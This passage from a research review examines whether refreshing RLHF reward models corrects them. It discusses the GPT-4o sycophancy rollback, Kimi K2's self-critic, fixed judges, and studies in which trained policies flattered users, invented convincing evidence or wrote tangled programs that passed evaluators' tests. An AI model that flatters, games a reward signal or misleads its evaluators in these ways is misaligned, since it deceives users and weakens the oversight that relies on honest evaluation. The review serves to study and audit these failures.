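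Meta asks its annotators which response is more engaging, so its results support correction towards what engages people, which may or may not be what they endorse. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions is a closer measure of endorsement. It fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, although an AI judge did the counting. A short survey asking people in each arm of the A/B tests whether they were glad to have spent the time would measure endorsement more directly.

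Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether they would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues judged these models unsafe to use directly as rewards. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly farewells are common, so a model trained on these reactions learns to favour flattery. Users also tend to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the model learns to favour long answers over useful questions. Meta now uses the predictions only to help choose responses for the policy to imitate. The predictions would not have given reliable warning of problems either, because in a small study their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

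### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

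The ratings had much of what makes fresh labels useful, because they came from people and concerned responses that ChatGPT had given. But users can favour agreeable answers, as human raters do in other preference data. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it used memory and newer data, so its account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. This weakens the case for treating live tests as proof that users endorse a model's behaviour, since their approval in these tests agreed with the faulty reward.

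### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI refreshes an AI judge instead of a model of human choices. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter language model that grades its own responses to open-ended requests, such as creative writing. The model compares its responses in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, such as clarity and objectivity, and others forbid specific tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question. Human annotators write further rubrics for particular instructions.

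Human judgement therefore enters through the rubrics and the preference data used to initially train the critic. But the rubrics don't fully determine the critic's judgements. Moonshot can make some of them mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its "internal priors". The researchers present this as a way to keep the critic aligned with the policy's changing behaviour. That goal is questionable if nothing else holds the standard in place, because joint drift would also produce a critic that adapts to whatever the policy does.

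As a safeguard, Moonshot keeps training the critic on the current policy's responses to tasks with checkable results. Its researchers write that the critic then recalibrates its standards "in lockstep with the policy's evolution", and that better judgement on checkable tasks carries over to subjective ones.

Some of what the critic learns from mathematics problems could carry over to tasks without checkable answers. If confident and hesitant solutions are equally likely to be right, the critic would learn from their results not to reward confidence for its own sake. But a mathematics problem offers no evidence about which of two poems is better, or whether a grieving person wants advice or sympathy. Hong and colleagues' experiments with an answer checker support retraining on mathematics when the policy is also doing mathematics, which requires much less transfer between tasks.

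Moonshot doesn't report how often the critic agrees with people on open-ended responses before or after these updates, and it doesn't compare the updated critic with a frozen one. It says on its Kimi website that the critic "keeps improving its evaluation accuracy on the latest policy", again without figures. The published results are for the finished policy, Kimi K2, which ranked fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. The voters were outside the training loop, so their votes are good evidence that people liked the model, but they don't show whether updating the critic helped.

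According to an appendix, the rubrics may favour responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because they penalise disclaimers and hedging and reward a single clear answer. The model may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty. But the appendix lists only two prohibitions, against opening praise and against explaining why the response is good, and neither mentions hedging. Either the list is incomplete or the critic applies the rules more broadly than their wording suggests.

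This fault starts in the written standard, so it can occur without any drift between policy and critic. Training on checkable tasks may not remove it. If the grading of a mathematics problem gives no credit for admitting doubt, a confident guess scores at least as well as an honest "I'm not sure".

### A fixed public reward model

Some developers don't retrain their reward model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon training recipe that starts from a public model with 106 billion parameters. Most stages use rewards that are harder to exploit, such as checked answers and program tests. Only the last uses a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which is public and stays fixed throughout. Amazon collected no new human labels.

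Chang and colleagues put this stage last to give the policy less time to exploit the reward model. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29 of that stage. They also lowered the scores of overlong responses, since a policy can easily gain reward by writing longer responses that are no more useful.

A fixed reward model also limits which prompts are useful for training the policy. Chang and colleagues tried several sets of prompts and found that the reward model could not reliably score complex instructions or tasks that involve using tools. With one varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. They settled on prompts that suited the reward model, about 76,000 from HH-RLHF, a dataset that grew out of Anthropic's 2022 work, after filtering out defective examples. Bai and colleagues had instead updated the reward model as the policy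 changed.

The last stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks that Chang and colleagues monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 graded Arena-Hard, so the gains don't just reflect the Skywork model's preferences, but they could partly reflect preferences that the two models share.

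Chang and colleagues also tracked the policy's reward on Arena-Hard prompts during training and called this an external diagnostic. The prompts were new to the policy, but the Skywork model still scored the responses, so this check could not have detected over-optimisation.

*Rufus-Air* is evidence that a short run against a fixed judge can work when most of the training uses more reliable rewards. It doesn't show that the judge would stay reliable over a longer run, or that an updated judge would have done worse.

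### The missing comparison

Outsiders can rarely check these claims. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to iterative training for open-source developers, notes that the data, models and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results are not fully public. Companies also have more reason to describe a pipeline that led to a successful product than one they abandoned. Meta's account of version 12 is valuable partly because companies rarely report such failures, and even it presents the failure as a setback on the way to better versions.

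Improvement across successive versions is especially hard to interpret because other parts of the system change along with the reward model. Nie and colleagues found in a separate test that adding image generation to version 9 raised engagement breadth by 1.7%, about the same as that version's entire gain. In another test, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm added 1.5%. The reward model improved over the same period, but its contribution could be large or close to zero.

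A direct test of refreshing a reward model would train two policies from the same checkpoint on the same prompts, one against the refreshed reward model and one against the old one. Among these reports, only the 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues comes close to this test, with a single pair of policies trained for helpfulness. Meta ran a similar experiment on prompts and found that using ones from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones raised engagement depth by 10.6%. Meta could have compared its September and December reward models in the same way, and asked users in both groups which version they would choose to keep.

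## Studies of human labellers and audits of fixed judges

To choose between an old reward model and a refreshed one, a developer needs reliable judgments. These usually come from people or a fixed judge, and both can become less reliable as the policy's responses become more convincing.

### Wrong answers that convinced people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people still notice a policy's mistakes after RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They trained it in two separate runs, one against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other against a general reward model built from users' votes between chatbot answers. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter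 coding model wrote Python programs. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple ones.

Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

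| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the outputs were barely more accurate. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained policy's outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval. The trained policy invented more believable evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

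Wen and colleagues' evaluators did the work that labellers would do in a second round, though the study didn't retrain a reward model on these verdicts. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, and a reward model trained on such verdicts would learn from more wrong labels than right ones.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The policy received so little of the passage that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. In reruns, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

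When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering, training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original failure to the missing text, but this explains only part of it. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but something else, perhaps the newer model, prevented the decline. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing people would find the corrected policy's remaining mistakes.

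*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that people with limited time can't check long articles either, and that many developers have to truncate text. The first point is a fair defence of using a poorly informed judge, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy, which then has little to gain from being truthful.

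This criticism applies less to the programming result. The code cut off about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. There were only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049). Overall, the experiment is good evidence about training against a judge that can't check answers, but much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF.

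Other studies have found similar weaknesses. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators relied heavily on a response's length, formality and number of citations. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of top-rated responses to more than 80%, but the policy also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

### When labellers prefer agreement

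People can also prefer a worse answer because it agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues work out when training amplifies this. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree with it. At the exact optimum of the usual objective, training changes that share by

p(1 − p) × (M for agreeing responses − M for correcting responses) / M for all responses,

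where M is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses in question. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M is higher for agreeing responses. When β is large, this amounts to comparing average scores, but when β is small, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The corrections average only 0.5, so training with β at 10 makes agreement more common. With β at 1, the few excellent corrections dominate and agreement becomes rarer.

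The gap in scores comes from labels on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. If labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the sign of the gap depends on the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing response, so they can choose it in most comparisons and still give it a lower average score. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose it in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores agreement lower on average.

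Retraining the reward model on fresh samples does not remove biases that labellers share, including a preference for responses that agree with the user. Once the policy agrees almost every time, few pairs contain one response that agrees and one that doesn't.

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each prompt with a mistaken belief, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of several responses from a different policy. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

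The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so the scores may partly reflect tone or confidence. The tests also involved no new human labels, so the labellers' bias is inferred from the reward models' scores. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the responses, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. Nobody has tested this in their setting, but users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update in OpenAI's live tests. Developers can reduce the risk by having someone else label the responses.

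### Temporary shifts among labellers

Labellers' standards may also change temporarily. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters who work under prolonged stress or read many distressing conversations. Such raters might start to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If a share f of labels is given in this state, and the state changes the probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the average label moves by f × δ.

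If 20% of labels come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47 in that reply's favour. A reward model that fits this split raises the comforting reply's relative score by 0.12, and the optimal policy's odds of writing it rise by a factor of exp(0.12/β). The factor is 1.13 when β is 1 and 3.3 when β is 0.1.

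Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't help, because f and δ stay the same. It also adds less information than the headcount suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements correlate at 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The effect of a temporary shift depends on which data the developers keep. If the shift affects every label in one of five equal batches, f is 20% for a reward model trained on all five, and later batches lower it further. For a reward model trained only on the affected batch, f is 100%, so the even split becomes 65 to 35 and, with β at 0.1, the odds of the comforting reply rise almost 500-fold. A policy that continues from its latest checkpoint could still favour the comforting reply after the raters have recovered.

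These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of preference raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Their proposed pilot study would look for comforting language in the outputs of public models, and they acknowledge that it couldn't show whether the raters' state had caused that language.

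They also warn that a reward model that has learned such a shift will look accurate on held-out labels from the same raters.

### A frozen judge that stayed calibrated

A fixed judge avoids this problem as long as it stays accurate on the policy's new responses. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is a language model with about 26 billion parameters that estimates the probability that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The researchers average its estimates over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", adjust the result with two constants fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and freeze everything before policy training begins.

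If a judge is calibrated, 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are right. On the 25,600 answers the policy produced during training, the frozen judge's probabilities differed from the true frequencies by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary language-model judge built on the same base model. The frozen judge underrated the policy's answers by four to six points throughout the 100 training steps, and the gap didn't widen.

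The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, also rose, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Using the answer key as the reward gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. A judge therefore does not always need to be updated, at least where answers can be checked.

The conditions were favourable, though, because the judge was about 15 times as large as the policy and the run was short. The result also comes from a single run with one random seed. The fixed reward model in Hong and colleagues' mathematics experiments failed only after about 120 steps, although steps in the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

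Calibration also got worse on harder or less familiar material. When the researchers trained a policy only on problems it mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being right, but 17% were. On programming problems, only 74% of the answers the judge rated above 90% were right. Refitting the two constants on 100 labelled programs reduced the average error from 14 to 9 points. This kind of adjustment changes the probabilities but not the ranking of answers, so it can't remove a blind spot.

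Replacing a fixed judge with a stronger one may not help much either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared AI judges with human labels on 120 customer-service episodes and found that using a larger model of the same kind made little difference. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better, but giving it the company's written rules made it too strict, and its score on one of the three labelled questions fell by 0.156, to 0.580.

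A language model may also be least accurate as a judge on questions where it most needs outside information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an AI judge was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on questions where a model could correct its answer only with a user's feedback than on questions where it could correct its answer alone.

### Errors that several judges share

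Developers can also combine several judges, which helps to the extent that their errors are independent. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the reference. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

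All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Standard methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an equally skilled panel of independent judges.

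Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on preference pairs with trusted labels. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone, with a majority vote that was right on 91.5% of pairs compared with their 93.3%.

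Disagreement between judges can still identify doubtful rewards. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on medical questions and scored it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Averaging two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307, lower than the 0.338 from the better judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most.

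The best result, 0.364, came from a different pair of judges, with more weight given to the more confident one. GPT-4o-mini was one of those judges and also graded the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. On science questions with known answers, the method improved accuracy only from 40.6% to 41.2%. The method relies on disagreement between the judges, so it can't detect a response that both overrate. Averaging reward models from successive rounds has the same weakness if they were trained on the same biased labels.

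### Auditing a refreshed judge

An audit can start with the basic test for correction, which compares a frozen earlier judge and the refreshed judge with outside labels on the same current pairs. People supply these labels without seeing either judge's verdict or knowing which version of the policy wrote a response.

Asking people to approve the judge's verdicts would be quicker but less reliable. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

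Most of the labels should go to pairs where the two judges disagree, because the other pairs can't change the difference in their accuracy. Suppose the judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs, and people side with the refreshed judge on 120 and the frozen judge on 80. The refreshed judge's rate of agreement with people is then four percentage points higher across the whole sample, and a split this uneven would rarely occur by chance. A split of 30 to 20 has the same proportions but is weak evidence. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) concludes that many human comparisons of models are too small to detect the differences they are meant to measure, and that an inconclusive result often means too little data rather than no difference.

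Random mistakes by labellers make a real difference between judges look smaller. If the refreshed judge is right in 70% of the disagreements and labellers are right 75% of the time, they will side with it in 60% of them. More labels solve this problem. But if labellers had the 58.5% error rate from the reading experiment, they would side with the better judge only 47% of the time, and more labels would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

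Developers therefore need some further comparisons, each of which covers a weakness in the others.

| Comparison | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen and refreshed judges on current pairs | Where retraining changed the verdicts, without new labels | Which judge is right |
| Both judges and blind labels on current pairs | Whether retraining corrected the judge | Errors that labellers share with the refreshed judge |
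| Both judges' scores for old responses | Whether the refreshed judge scores the same text more generously | Whether either judge ranks responses correctly |
| New blind labels and original labels on old pairs | A change in the labellers' standards | A bias that both groups of labellers have |
| Blind labels and slow expert checks on current pairs | Mistakes that convince people in a hurry | Mistakes that experts can't detect either |

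If the frozen judge matches people as well as the refreshed one does, and both match them closely, the developers can skip the refresh. They should also label a random sample of pairs on which the judges agree, because the audit would otherwise miss errors that both judges make. Prompts unlike the judge's training data are worth including too, since the warning about version 12 of Meta's social chatbot came from internal conversations.

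The slow checks can be few, but they need to be independent of the ordinary labels. In the reading experiment, for example, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. For a question about medicine or law, an expert might need to look up each claim instead of judging how well the answer reads.

Finally, the audit should include responses that the policy no longer writes, such as the three-sentence answer about the wool jumper. Developers can take these from an early checkpoint or ask a person to write them, and pair them with current responses.
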